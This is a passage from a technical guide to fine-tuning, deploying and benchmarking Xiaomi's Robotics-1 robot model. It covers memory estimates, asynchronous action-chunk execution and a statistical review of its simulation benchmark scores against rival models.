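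Deciding when to stop training is harder. In Xiaomi's pre-training experiments with 2,500 and 5,000 hours of data, the error on held-out recordings first fell and then rose, a sign that the model had begun to memorize its examples. A team with ten hours of data should expect this too, perhaps quite early. It can set aside some demonstrations, save checkpoints at intervals and measure each checkpoint's error on those demonstrations. The checkpoint with the lowest error doesn't always work best on the robot, so it is worth trying two or three.

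### Memory and computing time

Fine-tuning needs its extra memory mostly for the optimizer, the rule that adjusts the weights. The usual choice is Adam, which keeps two running averages for every parameter: $m$ for the gradient $g$ (the direction in which the loss rises) and $s$ for its square. Leaving out a correction for the first few steps, each update is

$$m\leftarrow\beta_1m+(1-\beta_1)g,\qquad s\leftarrow\beta_2s+(1-\beta_2)g^2,\qquad \theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{s}+\varepsilon}$$

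where $\eta$ is the learning rate and the other Greek letters apart from $\theta$ are fixed constants. In a common setup each parameter takes 2 bytes for the weight, 2 for the gradient, 4 for a more precise copy of the weight and 4 for each average, 16 bytes in all. For the 5.1B variant that comes to about 82 GB before activations, the intermediate results that training has to store. A graphics card with 80 GB is therefore too small by itself, though several cards can divide the load.

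Training only the diffusion transformer takes much less memory. In the 5.1B variant, the transformer has 604 million parameters and Qwen3-VL has 4.4 billion. Qwen3-VL's weights would stay frozen and take 2 bytes each.

| Variant | Training everything | Training only the diffusion transformer | Success on four household tasks without fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6B | 42 GB | 12 GB | 61% |
| 5.1B | 82 GB | 18 GB | 75% |
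| 10.5B | 168 GB | 42 GB | 79% |

The success rates come from Xiaomi and are for models with 20,000 hours of pre-training. The memory figures are estimates that leave out activations. Going from 5.1B to 10.5B doubles the memory and raises the success rate by four percentage points. Going from 5.1B down to 2.6B lowers the success rate by fourteen points, though a team that fine-tunes on a single task may see a smaller gap.

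With Qwen3-VL fixed, the model can't adapt how it processes images, which may hurt performance if the new robot's cameras have an unusual position or lens. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a compromise that leaves each large weight matrix unchanged and trains two narrow matrices whose product is added to it. In the 5.1B variant, Qwen3-VL has a hidden size of 2,560. For a 2,560 by 2,560 matrix, two narrow matrices of width 16 have 81,920 parameters in total, about 1.25% of the original 6.6 million. The reported announcement mentions neither LoRA nor training only one of the networks, so a team may have to add these options itself.

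Computing time looks manageable. By a rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token, so an example with 800 tokens requires about $6\times4.4\times10^9\times800\approx2\times10^{13}$ operations in Qwen3-VL. Sampling 36 hours of demonstrations ten times a second gives 1.3 million examples. A card that sustains 400 trillion operations a second would take about 19 hours to go through them once, and eight cards would take two to three hours. The actual time depends on the number of cameras, the image size and how many passes the model needs.

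### Four tasks the model had not seen

Xiaomi tested this kind of adaptation on four tasks excluded from its in-house robot data. In phone packing, the robot uses both arms to put a phone and its manual into a box and close the lid. In printer refilling, it passes floppy sheets of paper from one gripper to the other and slides them into the tray. In laundry loading, it opens a washing machine, brings the basket over, transfers the clothes, moves the basket away and closes the door. In box packing, it picks out five objects named in the instruction.

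The full set of demonstrations came to 144 hours. For a low-data version, Xiaomi kept a quarter of the recordings for each task, 36 hours in total, with at most 10.3 hours for any one task. It fine-tuned Robotics-1, Robotics-0 and π0.5 on each set and ran ten trials per task. Xiaomi's project page has the results for Robotics-1 and π0.5, here as successes out of ten:

| Task | Robotics-1, 36 hours | π0.5, 36 hours | Robotics-1, 144 hours | π0.5, 144 hours |
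|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone packing | 7 | 3 | 8 | 4 |
| Printer refilling | 7 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Laundry loading | 8 | 4 | 10 | 5 |
| Box packing | 8 | 7 | 10 | 10 |
| All four | 30 of 40 (75%) | 16 of 40 (40%) | 34 of 40 (85%) | 21 of 40 (53%) |

With 40 trials, the success rates have wide 95% confidence intervals (Wilson's method), from 60% to 86% for 30 successes and from 26% to 55% for 16. The intervals don't overlap, so the lead over π0.5 in the low-data setting is very unlikely to be due to chance in the trials. With 144 hours of data, the intervals are 71% to 93% and 37% to 67%, which also suggests a real difference.

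Results for single tasks are much less certain. Seven successes out of ten are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 40% to 89%. Printer refilling dropped from seven successes to six with four times as much data, but a difference of one trial is no reason to think that more data hurts. The totals for Robotics-1 also don't clearly show that the extra 108 hours helped, since equally good models could easily get 30 and 34 successes. A team might reasonably start with ten hours, measure the result and then decide whether to record more.

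Xiaomi also scored partial progress. Each of the five steps in the laundry task is worth 20%, while in the printer task, inserting the paper fully is worth 30% and returning the arms to rest is worth 10%. With 36 hours of data, Robotics-1 averaged 90% progress across the four tasks and π0.5 averaged 66%. Excluding successful trials, Robotics-1's ten failures averaged about 60% and π0.5's twenty-four averaged 43%. On laundry, Robotics-1 averaged 96%, so its two failed trials each missed one step. According to Xiaomi, π0.5 struggled to open the washing machine, and Robotics-0 never completed the laundry task with the smaller dataset.

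### How far the result carries over

Xiaomi ran the baselines itself. For π0.5 it followed the official openpi procedure, which was reasonable because an outside team would probably do the same. But that procedure doesn't necessarily produce the best results π0.5 can achieve. The notes to *openpi (pi0.6 Custom Version)*, an unofficial modified copy, state that it supports only the flow-matching part of π0.5 for training. Physical Intelligence's engineers might have got a better score because they have internal code and more experience tuning the model.

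A bigger concern is that the robot was probably of a kind that appears in those 7,200 hours. Xiaomi kept the tasks out of its post-training data, but the technical report does not describe the robot as new. If it wasn't, Robotics-1 only had to learn the tasks, while π0.5 had to learn both the tasks and the robot. An outside team with a different robot would be closer to π0.5's position. The comparison with Robotics-0 eases this concern a little. Xiaomi had also trained that model on data from its own robots and fine-tuned it with the same asynchronous recipe, but it managed no more than two successes in ten on printer refilling with the smaller dataset, so familiarity with Xiaomi's hardware can't be the whole explanation.

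The phrase "under 10 hours per task" can also mislead. Xiaomi fine-tuned on the data from all four tasks, apparently in a single run, so the model had 36 hours of data to adapt to the robot, the cameras and the operators' style. Someone with nine hours of data from one task has a quarter of that. The tasks have little in common, which limits how much training on one could have helped with the others, but all of them require smooth control of the arms.

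Xiaomi credits the advantage to its large-scale pre-training and its post-training together. The experiment doesn't show how much each contributed, because it didn't include a version of Robotics-1 that went through only one of them. This hardly matters to a team choosing between released models, which can fine-tune Robotics-1 and π0.5 on the same demonstrations from its own robot and see which does better.

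Such a test takes more trials than Xiaomi ran, unless the gap between the models is as large as Xiaomi's. A team needs about 150 trials per model to have a four-in-five chance of distinguishing a 75% success rate from a 60% one. At five minutes per trial, that is more than 12 hours of robot time per model, longer than it took to record the demonstrations for any one of Xiaomi's four tasks in the low-data setting.

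## Inference code: from checkpoint to robot motion

A fine-tuned checkpoint outputs rescaled numbers that describe gripper movements, and motors can't use these numbers directly. The inference code collects the camera images and the robot's state, runs the model, converts its output into commands and sends each command at the right moment. A mistake in any of these steps can make a good checkpoint look bad, often without an error message.

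### From camera images to motor commands

The program first loads the weights with their settings and conversion factors. One setting is the length of the action chunk, which can differ between checkpoints of the same model. For Robotics-0, Xiaomi used chunks of 30 actions on real robots, 10 in the LIBERO and CALVIN simulations, and 4 in SimplerEnv.

For each new chunk, the code gathers an image from every camera and a reading of the robot's state, but the devices don't all report at the same instant. If the gripper is moving at 30 cm per second and a wrist image is 33 milliseconds older than the state, the image shows the gripper a centimetre behind its reported position. Xiaomi's deployment method for Robotics-0 therefore timestamps the images and state readings and, 30 times a second, groups those closest to the sampling time, as in training.

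After the model has run, the code undoes the rescaling, discards the values for parts the robot lacks and turns each relative gripper pose into a target measured from the robot's base:

$$\hat T_{t+i} = T_t\, a_{t+i}$$

Here $T_t$ has to be the gripper's pose when the cameras took the images. If the arm moves 3 cm while the model computes and the code uses the pose at the end of the computation, every target will be 3 cm too far along. The mistake has no effect if the robot stands still during the computation, so a team may not notice it until they let the robot keep moving.

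Next, the code calculates joint angles that put the gripper at the target, which is called inverse kinematics. Many commercial arms do this themselves. A six-joint arm can often reach the same pose in several ways, for example with the elbow up or down, and the code should choose the one closest to the current angles so that the arm doesn't swing round mid-task. Sometimes no solution exists, so the code needs a fallback, such as stopping or moving to the nearest reachable pose.

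Finally, a low-level controller drives the motors towards those angles, typically correcting them hundreds of times a second.

### Software, graphics card and speed

As with the training code, a team has to look up the deployment commands, software versions and supported graphics cards in the repository. It should also check whether the code controls a particular robot or only returns action chunks.

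The predecessor, Robotics-0, took 80 milliseconds to compute a chunk on an NVIDIA RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card with 24 GB of memory. At two bytes per parameter, the 5.1B variant of Robotics-1 would fit comfortably on that card, while the 10.5B variant would leave only about 3 GB for everything else.

Robotics-1 may well take longer than 80 milliseconds on the same card. Xiaomi gave Robotics-0's diffusion transformer only 16 layers to save time. The one in Robotics-1 is narrower than Qwen3-VL but has the same number of layers, 36 in the 5.1B variant. Five flow-matching steps therefore pass through 180 layers in sequence, up from 80. Faster software could offset this, so a team should time the released code on its own computer, from when the cameras take the images to when the first command goes out.

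### Stopping to compute, or computing on the move

In synchronous execution, the robot carries out part of a chunk, stops, takes new images and waits for the next chunk. If it carries out 15 actions at 30 per second, it moves for 500 milliseconds and then stands still for 80 milliseconds, which is Robotics-0's latency. It therefore spends 14% of its time waiting, and its motion is jerky.

Asynchronous execution avoids the wait by computing the next chunk while the robot carries out the remaining actions of the old one. But the new chunk may not continue the old one's motion. If the old chunk was taking the gripper round the right side of a cup and the new one, generated from different noise, goes round the left, the gripper will lurch sideways at the switch.

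Xiaomi handles this by giving the model the next few actions of the old chunk, which the robot will carry out before the new chunk is ready. The code places them, without noise, at the beginning of the new chunk as an action prefix. The diffusion transformer then generates only the actions that follow.

### Lining up the two chunks

At 30 actions per second, 80 milliseconds is 2.4 actions. Commands go out at fixed intervals, so the new chunk can take over from the old one three actions after the images it is based on were captured.

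Take a gripper that moves forward at 1 cm per action. The code takes new images after 15 actions and uses a prefix of four. (The latency and control rate are Xiaomi's figures for Robotics-0, while the 15 and the four are only for illustration.)

| Time since the new images | Action the robot starts | Target, measured from the old starting point |
|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | Old chunk, action 16 | 16 cm |
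| 33 ms | Old chunk, action 17 | 17 cm |
| 67 ms | Old chunk, action 18 | 18 cm |
| 100 ms | New chunk, action 4 (same as old action 19) | 19 cm |
| 133 ms | New chunk, action 5 | Newly generated |

The new chunk arrives at 80 milliseconds, while the robot is executing action 18 of the old chunk. The code skips the first three actions of the new chunk because their time has passed. If it started with action 1, it would send the gripper back from 18 cm to 16 cm.

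With Robotics-1, the code also has to convert the prefix, because the model's gripper poses are relative to the start of each chunk. The new chunk starts at 15 cm, so old actions 16 to 19 enter the prefix as 1, 2, 3 and 4 cm.

The prefix must last at least as long as the computation, or the robot will run out of committed actions. When training Robotics-0, Xiaomi randomly varied the prefix from zero to six actions. The robot needs a zero-length prefix for the first chunk, when it has no committed actions, and again after an interruption. Six actions last 200 milliseconds. If the 10.5B variant took 160 milliseconds, twice as long as Robotics-0, it would need five actions, which is still within the trained range. A team with a latency of 300 milliseconds would need nine, and would have to train with longer prefixes or lower the control rate.

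Latency also varies between runs, especially if the images travel over a wireless network, so the prefix has to be long enough for the slow runs. In July Xiaomi showed uncut footage of Robotics-1 packing luggage, a task that takes more than ten minutes. At one chunk every half second, ten minutes requires 1,200 chunks, so a timing fault that occurs once in a thousand chunks would have about a 70% chance of occurring at least once.

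The robot also reacts a little later. In the example above, new images first affect its movement after 133 milliseconds, whereas a robot that stopped and waited could respond after 80 milliseconds.

### Training the model not to copy

Neighbouring actions in a recording are usually similar. Given a prefix of 1, 2, 3 and 4 cm, a model can predict 5, 6 and 7 without using the images and be nearly right for most of a smooth movement. Training can therefore produce a model that relies too much on the prefix. On the robot, such a model might move the gripper past the sheet of paper it was supposed to pick up.

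Xiaomi's main countermeasure is to change the diffusion transformer's attention mask to what it calls a Λ-shape mask. Each new action can attend to the images, the instruction, the robot's state and a limited number of actions just before it. If that number were three, action 5 could use prefix actions 2, 3 and 4 to continue the movement smoothly. Action 8 could use only actions 5, 6 and 7, so it would have to rely more on the images and instruction.

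The mask makes copying harder but can't rule it out, because it blocks only direct attention to the prefix. Action 5 takes in information from the prefix in one layer, and action 8 can get it from action 5 in the next. Over 16 layers, a good deal of information could pass along the chunk this way.

Xiaomi also changed the loss. When the prefix is not empty, it gives more weight to examples where the model's predicted actions are far from the recorded ones. Copying works well in the middle of a long reach but badly when the gripper has to stop, turn or close, so those moments count for more. A possible drawback is that an operator's sudden mistakes, which are also hard to predict, may get extra weight.

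Xiaomi also adds 10 to the position numbers of the noisy actions, which mark their places in the chunk, to help the model distinguish them from the committed actions. Xiaomi's Robotics-0 project page describes a further technique, which randomly hides some of the prefix actions during training but always leaves the last few visible. This gives the model less of a trend to extend while keeping the actions it needs for a smooth join.

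### What asynchronous execution gained

Xiaomi compared four systems on a robot with two six-joint arms: Robotics-0 with the full method, Robotics-0 with a plain action prefix, synchronous Robotics-0, and synchronous π0.5. In the towel task, the robot had to take a towel from a tray, flatten it, fold it twice and put it aside. Each system worked for two half-hour sessions. The full method folded 1.2 towels per minute and the other three about 1.0, or roughly 72 towels against 60 over the hour. The 12-towel lead is encouraging but could partly be luck.

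The plain-prefix version is the most informative comparison. It never had to stop and wait, yet it was no faster than the synchronous systems. When it accidentally gripped several layers of a towel, flinging could not flatten the towel, but it often kept flinging without letting go and grasping again. Xiaomi attributes this to copying from the prefix, which fits the behaviour. Because the full method differs from the plain prefix in several ways, the test doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the mask.

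In the other task, the robot took Lego structures apart and sorted the bricks by colour. The full method sorted the most bricks per minute, but the two synchronous systems sorted a slightly larger share of the bricks correctly. According to Xiaomi, the asynchronous versions reacted less quickly and gripped less precisely, and the strain sometimes shot a brick out of the workspace. For delicate work with no time pressure, a team might prefer a synchronous system, which lets the robot stop and wait.

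A model has to be trained for asynchronous execution of this kind. For the Lego task, Xiaomi trained Robotics-0 for 40,000 steps with a batch size of 2,048, and for the towel task it trained for 80,000 steps. The fine-tuned Robotics-1 models that refilled printers and loaded laundry used the same recipe. But Xiaomi doesn't mention prefixes when it describes the general post-training stage on 10,000 hours. If the released general checkpoint never learned to use them, a team should run it synchronously until it has fine-tuned the model with them. Alternatively, the team could use Real-Time Chunking, an earlier method that also keeps the committed actions fixed and fits the rest of the chunk to them, but requires no extra training.

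### Moving the model to another robot

A team with a different robot has to supply most of the system around the model, including the cameras. Xiaomi's two-armed robot for the Robotics-0 tests had a camera on each wrist and an external camera showing the whole scene. The more closely a new camera setup matches those in the training data, the less the model has to relearn. The code also has to pass the images to the model in the order used in training.

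The model learns from the images where the cameras are relative to the arm, so nobody has to measure it. But the cameras have to stay where they were during the demonstrations. If someone later knocks a wrist camera a few degrees out of place, every image from it will differ slightly from those the model trained on.

The gripper needs more careful measurement. If its axes are off by 5 degrees, a 5 cm push ends up about 4 mm to one side, which is harmless when handling a cushion but enough to fail with an earbud. The team also has to find out which point on the gripper the pose describes. If the code places that point 2 cm from its true position, a quarter turn of the gripper can leave the fingertips 2.8 cm from their target. If the team corrects the axes during data conversion, it has to reverse that correction before sending commands to the robot.

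The low-level controller receives 30 targets a second and must fill in the motion between them. Its stiffness also affects how hard the arm presses when a target lies slightly beyond a surface, from gently for a compliant arm to much harder for a very stiff one.

The base controller should stop the base if no new command arrives within a fraction of a second. Robotics-1 controls the base by velocity, so if the program crashes, the base could keep driving at its last commanded speed, say half a metre per second, until something stops it. The arm's targets are positions, so after a crash it normally finishes its last movement and holds still.

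The robot also needs an emergency stop that works without the model, and limits on speed, force and working area that apply to every command. A stop has to cancel the actions still waiting in the current chunk. Otherwise, when someone switches the arm back on, it may carry out old actions after the objects or the arm have moved. On restart, the code should take new images and begin with an empty prefix.

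On the robot, the model outputs a sequence of actions, with no separate signal that the task is finished. A person can watch and end the run, or a second program can check the images.

### Running the model and completing a task

If a checkpoint loads without errors, it has the right number of weights in the right places. If it also moves the arm smoothly, most of the inference code works, but the robot may still be unable to do a useful job.

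Xiaomi's version without pre-training on actions should have run as fast as the pre-trained 5.1B model, but it failed every attempt at putting shoes away, while the pre-trained model succeeded in 75% of its trials. The 10.5B model succeeded in 92%, so a larger model can be worth a longer wait for each chunk of actions. On tidying a sofa, however, the two sizes did about equally well, with the 5.1B model at 80% and the 10.5B model at 77%.

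Those models worked without fine-tuning in unfamiliar homes, but Xiaomi's post-training data included all four tasks (putting away shoes, packing a bag, organising a table and tidying a sofa). It did not include printer refilling or the other tasks for which Xiaomi fine-tuned the model. A team can expect the released model to work without fine-tuning only if its robot and task both resemble those in the training data.

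When a robot fails, two tests help locate the cause. In the first, the team replays the actions from one of its recorded demonstrations through the command conversion, without the model. With the objects in their original places, the arm should roughly repeat the demonstration. If it doesn't, the fault is in the conversion, the timing or the controller. In the second, the team gives the model the recorded images and compares its predicted actions with the recorded ones. A poor match on a demonstration from the fine-tuning data suggests that the training failed or the code is preparing the inputs incorrectly.

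## Benchmark evaluation code: what the scores measure and how to check them

The evaluation code in Xiaomi's August release lets a team test a checkpoint without a robot by running it in a simulator, a program that computes how a virtual arm and the objects around it move. The team can measure a success rate over thousands of trials and, if Xiaomi has published the right checkpoints, compare the result with the scores from July.

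### What the code covers

In its August announcement, Xiaomi promised evaluation code for "related" (相关) benchmarks but did not name them, according to 凤凰网科技. The obvious candidates are the four in Xiaomi's technical report: RoboCasa, RoboCasa365, VLABench and RoboDojo. Xiaomi may have included only some of these, so a team can check the GitHub repository for the one it needs.

The evaluation code also needs a checkpoint trained for the same benchmark. Each benchmark has its own virtual robot and cameras, and developers normally train a model on the benchmark's demonstrations before testing it. A score of 74.5% on RoboCasa therefore comes from a checkpoint tuned for RoboCasa. The general checkpoint would probably do much worse there.

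Xiaomi published such checkpoints for Robotics-0, but whether it has done so for Robotics-1 is unconfirmed. OpenGalaxea's *G05 RoboDojo Checkpoints and Training Assets* is an example of what to look for. It provides a checkpoint specifically for RoboDojo's simulated tests and names the adapter that connects the checkpoint to the benchmark. It also includes a checksum, which is a short code calculated from the file that shows whether the download is intact.

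For each trial, the evaluation code places the objects and runs the model until the task succeeds or time runs out. The simulator supplies the camera images and carries out the action chunks. It also tracks every object's position, so the code can detect success automatically, for instance by checking whether the fridge door has closed.

Xiaomi came first on all four benchmarks in July. The relative leads in the last column are from Xiaomi's project page.

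| Benchmark | Robotics-1 | Runner-up | Lead in percentage points | Relative lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboCasa | 74.5% | World2Act, 72.6% | 1.9 | 2.6% |
| RoboCasa365 | 57.4% | ABot-M0.6, 46.6% | 10.8 | 23.2% |
| VLABench | 59.1% | ERVLA, 53.2% | 5.9 | 11.1% |
| RoboDojo | 13.93% | Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA, 8.80% | 5.13 | 58.3% |

The relative leads need careful interpretation because the largest is on RoboDojo, where Robotics-1 fails about six trials in seven. The Decoder's *Xiaomi-Robotics-1 shows that more data beats bigger models* (2026) also notes that success rates on that benchmark remain low.

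### RoboCasa: a lead that could be luck

RoboCasa has 24 kitchen tasks for a single arm, such as moving objects, opening doors and operating a coffee machine. Xiaomi trained on what it calls the official set of 300 synthetic (software-generated) demonstrations. This figure is probably per task, since 300 in total would be only about a dozen for each.

The test uses five kitchens, two of them in styles the model has not seen, and objects that were not in the training data. Xiaomi ran 100 trials per task, or 2,400 in all.

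A success rate from 2,400 trials would come out slightly different if someone ran them again. If World2Act's score also comes from 2,400 trials, and all the trials are independent, the standard error of the difference between the two models is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.745\times0.255}{2400}+\frac{0.726\times0.274}{2400}}\approx 0.013$$

or about 1.3 percentage points. The lead of 1.9 points is only one and a half times that. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.6 to 4.4 points, so it includes the possibility that World2Act is slightly better. Two equally good models would show a gap at least this large about 14% of the time.

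The calculation is approximate. Both models were tested on the same 24 tasks, and if some tasks are easy for all models and others are hard, the formula somewhat overstates the sampling error. It also ignores variation between training runs. If Xiaomi trained the same model twice with the examples in a different order, the two checkpoints could easily differ by a point.

NVIDIA, which makes robot simulators, warns developers that a success rate alone gives little indication of how reliable it is. RoboCasa's 2,400 trials are far more than the ten per task in Xiaomi's fine-tuning tests, but still too few to reliably distinguish a success rate of 74.5% from one of 72.6%.

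### RoboCasa365: combining familiar skills

RoboCasa365 extends RoboCasa to 365 tasks in more than 2,500 kitchens, with 3,200 objects. The standard test uses 50 of these tasks. Eighteen are atomic tasks, which require a single skill, such as closing the fridge or turning on the microwave. The other 32 are composite tasks, such as making tea or loading a dishwasher, which combine several skills.

Xiaomi trained on the official dataset, which has 100 demonstrations per task. That dataset includes 16 of the composite tasks and leaves out the other 16, so success on the second group depends on recombining skills learned elsewhere. The results for the three strongest models overall were:

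| Model | Atomic (18 tasks) | Composite, seen (16) | Composite, unseen (16) | All 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robotics-1 | 80.2% | 57.1% | 32.1% | 57.4% |
| ABot-M0.6 | 79.4% | 48.3% | 7.9% | 46.6% |
| ABot-M0.5 | 75.9% | 38.3% | 2.7% | 40.4% |

Robotics-1 and ABot-M0.6 score almost the same on atomic tasks. Robotics-1 leads by 10.8 points overall, and 7.7 of those points come from the unseen composite tasks. It more than doubled the previous best result on those tasks, which was 14.9% by Alibaba's Qwen-RobotManip. This is the most impressive of Xiaomi's simulation results, because a model can't do well on these tasks by memorizing demonstrations of them.

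Robotics-1 still fails on unseen composite tasks about two times out of three, partly because longer tasks offer more chances to fail. If each skill succeeded 80.2% of the time, independently of the others, a task with three skills would succeed 52% of the time and one with five skills 33%. But Robotics-1 reached 57.1% on the seen composite tasks, which are also long. Unless the unseen tasks are harder, most of the 25-point drop between seen and unseen tasks comes from the unseen tasks being new.

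Xiaomi has published two overall figures for this benchmark. The introduction to its technical report gives 57.6%, while the abstract and the results table give 57.4%. The report's Hugging Face page has both, with 57.6% in an earlier version of the abstract and 57.4% in Xiaomi's post below it. The scores for the three groups settle the matter:

$$\frac{18\times80.2+16\times57.1+16\times32.1}{50}=\frac{2870.8}{50}=57.4$$

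Rounding can't explain the 57.6% figure. Each group score is accurate to within 0.05 points, so the average weighted by number of tasks is too, and its true value lies between 57.37% and 57.47%. An unweighted average of the three groups would be 56.5%. Most likely, 57.6% came from an earlier run or draft and Xiaomi missed one place when correcting it. The difference has no practical importance, since it would amount to five trials in a test of 2,500.

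Xiaomi's technical report doesn't give the number of trials per task for this benchmark. Guo and colleagues tested Robotics-1 with 800 trials on the 16 unseen tasks, or 50 per task. If Xiaomi ran the same number, its 32.1% score has a margin of error of about three percentage points, which is much smaller than its lead.

### VLABench: changing one thing at a time

VLABench tests how well a model copes with changed conditions. Xiaomi trained on ten tasks, with 500 demonstrations each, and tested those tasks on five tracks. One track resembles the training data. The other four use unfamiliar kinds of object, require common-sense knowledge, give instructions that only imply what the person wants, or change the surface textures. Xiaomi ran 50 trials of each task on each track, or 2,500 in total.

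| Track | Robotics-1 | ERVLA | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like the training data | 75.6% | 69.7% | +5.9 |
| New object categories | 53.0% | 47.0% | +6.0 |
| Common sense | 48.4% | 44.0% | +4.4 |
| Implied instructions | 55.8% | 58.0% | −2.2 |
| New textures | 62.6% | 47.4% | +15.2 |
| Average | 59.1% | 53.2% | +5.9 |

If ERVLA had as many trials, the standard error of the overall difference is about 1.4 points, so the 5.9-point lead is statistically significant. More than half of that lead comes from the texture track, and the average lead on the other tracks is 3.5 points.

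A single track has only 500 trials per model, which gives a standard error of about three points. ERVLA's small advantage on implied instructions and Robotics-1's advantage on common sense could therefore both be chance. The texture result is much too large to be chance. The variety of places in Xiaomi's handheld recordings could plausibly explain it, but the benchmark score alone can't show this, because Xiaomi didn't report results for a version without pre-training on them.

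Besides complete success, VLABench reports a progress score, which gives credit for partly finished tasks, and an intention score, which measures whether the model understood the instruction. Robotics-1 leads on progress, with 70.3 against ERVLA's 65.9, but is slightly behind on intention, with 69.9 against 70.4. Its advantage over ERVLA therefore seems to lie more in carrying out tasks than in understanding instructions.

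### RoboDojo: first place with a low score

*RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026) describes a harder benchmark with 42 simulated tasks for a pair of ARX X5 arms mounted 60 cm apart. It tests five abilities: generalization, precision, long tasks, memory and open-ended instructions. The 12 generalization tasks, for example, vary the background and lighting, introduce new target objects and scatter up to 25 irrelevant objects on the table.

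To help models cope with this variety, the benchmark provides 100 extra training recordings of simple pick-and-place movements in random scenes. These recordings are unrelated to the test tasks, so models can't learn the solutions from them. Xiaomi describes the rest of its training only as following the official protocol.

| Ability | Robotics-1 | Best other model in Xiaomi's comparison |
|---|---|---|
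| Generalization | 17.00% | Spatial Forcing, 9.33% |
| Precision | 18.83% | X-VLA, 12.00% |
| Long tasks | 23.67% | Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA, 14.92% |
| Memory | 6.56% | Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA, 12.11% |
| Open-ended instructions | 3.58% | π0.5, 1.67% |
| Average | 13.93% | Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA, 8.80% |

Xiaomi doesn't report the number of trials, but it can be inferred from the percentages. Every memory result in its table, for all ten models, corresponds to a whole number of successes out of 900, or 150 trials for each of the six memory tasks. The generalization results fit 1,800 trials, which is also 150 for each of the 12 tasks. If the other tasks had the same number, the whole test took 6,300 trials, and Robotics-1 succeeded in about 918.

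That is 14.6% of the trials, slightly more than the official 13.93%. The official average weights each ability equally, however many tasks it has, so a memory task counts twice as much as a generalization task.

RoboDojo also has a partial-credit score, on which Robotics-1 got 20.07 and Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA got 13.07. News reports that give Xiaomi's RoboDojo result as 20 are citing this score, while those that give it as 14 are citing the success rate.

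Xiaomi attributes the low memory score to giving the model no earlier images during this evaluation. In one task, an object passes on a conveyor belt and disappears, and the robot later has to pick a matching one. In another, the robot watches a second arm put objects into a basket and then has to repeat the order. In the conveyor task, the current image no longer shows the object when the robot has to choose. If there were three equally likely kinds of object, a model that sees only that image would have to guess and would be right a third of the time.

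Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA, which does model memory, succeeded in 109 of the 900 trials, against 59 for Robotics-1. This supports Xiaomi's explanation, though the two models differ in many other ways. Memory alone is clearly not enough, since Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA still failed 88% of the trials. If Robotics-1 matched its score on these trials, Robotics-1's overall average would rise by only 1.1 points, to about 15%.

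Xiaomi also says that Robotics-1 "significantly outperforms" every other model on memory, which is too strong if it means statistical significance. The next best model, X-WAM, succeeded in 42 of 900 trials, 17 fewer than Robotics-1, and that gap is about 1.7 standard errors.

The result on open-ended instructions is even lower, at 43 successes in about 1,200 trials. Robotics-1 came first because the other models did even worse. For anyone who hopes to give a robot free-form instructions, this figure matters at least as much as the overall ranking.

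Compared with its predecessor, Robotics-1 is a big improvement. Robotics-0 averaged 4.18% on RoboDojo, less than a third of the new model's success rate.

### The leaderboards since July

Xiaomi-Robotics-1 ranked first on RoboCasa365 and RoboDojo as of 15 July 2026, the day before Xiaomi presented the model. Those rankings are nearly five months old, so they don't establish its rank in December.

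Guo and colleagues have published a score of 59.9% on RoboCasa365 with their modified version of Robotics-1, higher than Xiaomi's 57.4%.

According to RoboDojo, its public leaderboard covers 30 models. Xiaomi's table has ten, including Xiaomi's own. It includes G0, an older model from the Chinese company Galaxea, but not the newer G05. The leaderboard is a better place to check a ranking than any competitor's own table because AI MMLab Club, a non-profit foundation, maintains it without commercial funding.

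The original RoboCasa has no official leaderboard, according to GINIGEN-AI's *RoboCasa Kitchen Leaderboard*, a community effort to fill the gap. Xiaomi's first place there was based on a comparison with scores from other developers' papers, and its 1.9-point lead was never very secure.

### Rerunning a checkpoint

If Xiaomi has released the checkpoint behind a score, a team can check the score by rerunning the evaluation. The result may differ slightly because flow matching starts from random noise. Two runs of the RoboCasa test with the same checkpoint normally differ by up to 2.5 points, so a rerun at 73% would be consistent with Xiaomi's 74.5%, while one at 65% would suggest a problem.

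The problem may well be in the team's setup. On RoboCasa365, it is easy to test in the wrong kitchens. The benchmark divides its kitchens into a "pretrain" set and a "target" set. Hugging Face's *LeRobot documentation* says that LeRobot's evaluation tool chooses the set automatically when a user selects a standard group of tasks. OpenTau, another tool, uses the "pretrain" kitchens for every group unless the user changes the setting. So two teams could run tasks with the same names and get scores that aren't comparable.

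Missing object files can also change the test. RoboCasa crashes if it tries to place a kind of object whose files aren't installed. OpenTau avoids this by using only one collection of objects by default, but those may not be the objects Xiaomi used. RoboCasa also requires a particular version of LeRobot, Hugging Face's robotics library, that conflicts with the current one. A useful report of a rerun therefore gives the software versions, kitchens and object collections along with the score.

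The computing time needed for evaluation is manageable. If each trial took two minutes, 2,500 trials would take about 83 hours in sequence, or a little over ten hours with eight running in parallel. RoboDojo has more trials, but it can run different tasks and scenes at the same time, which helps.

A rerun on newly generated scenes can also catch a score inflated by checkpoint selection. Developers may report whichever saved checkpoint scored highest on the benchmark, and part of that checkpoint's advantage is likely to be luck, so its score tends to fall slightly on new scenes. Xiaomi doesn't describe how it chose its checkpoints, so this is worth testing.

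For a team that is adapting the model, the evaluation code may be most useful for comparing its own versions. Suppose it wants to know whether quantization hurts performance. It can run the original and the quantized checkpoint on the same 2,400 starting scenes and look only at the scenes where one succeeds and the other fails. If the original wins 100 of those and the quantized version 60 (invented figures), the difference is 40 trials, or 1.7 points. Its standard error is

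$$\frac{\sqrt{100+60}}{2400}\approx0.005$$

or half a percentage point. With separate sets of scenes it would be about 1.3 points, and the team couldn't have told the loss from chance. The same method would have given a much clearer answer about Robotics-1 and World2Act, but it requires the result of every trial, and Xiaomi's report has only averages.

### What a matching score would leave open

Even if a rerun confirms that Robotics-1 gets 57.4% on RoboCasa365, the comparison with other models could be unfair, because different groups trained them with different amounts of effort. Xiaomi's figures for π0.5 on this benchmark (39.6%, 7.1% and 1.2% on the three groups of tasks) match those in the benchmark's original paper, as summarized in Paper Notes' *RoboCasa365*. The benchmark's creators had no special reason to get the best out of π0.5. Guo and colleagues later used their method to nearly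 double its overall score of 16.9%, so the original result was well short of what the model could do.

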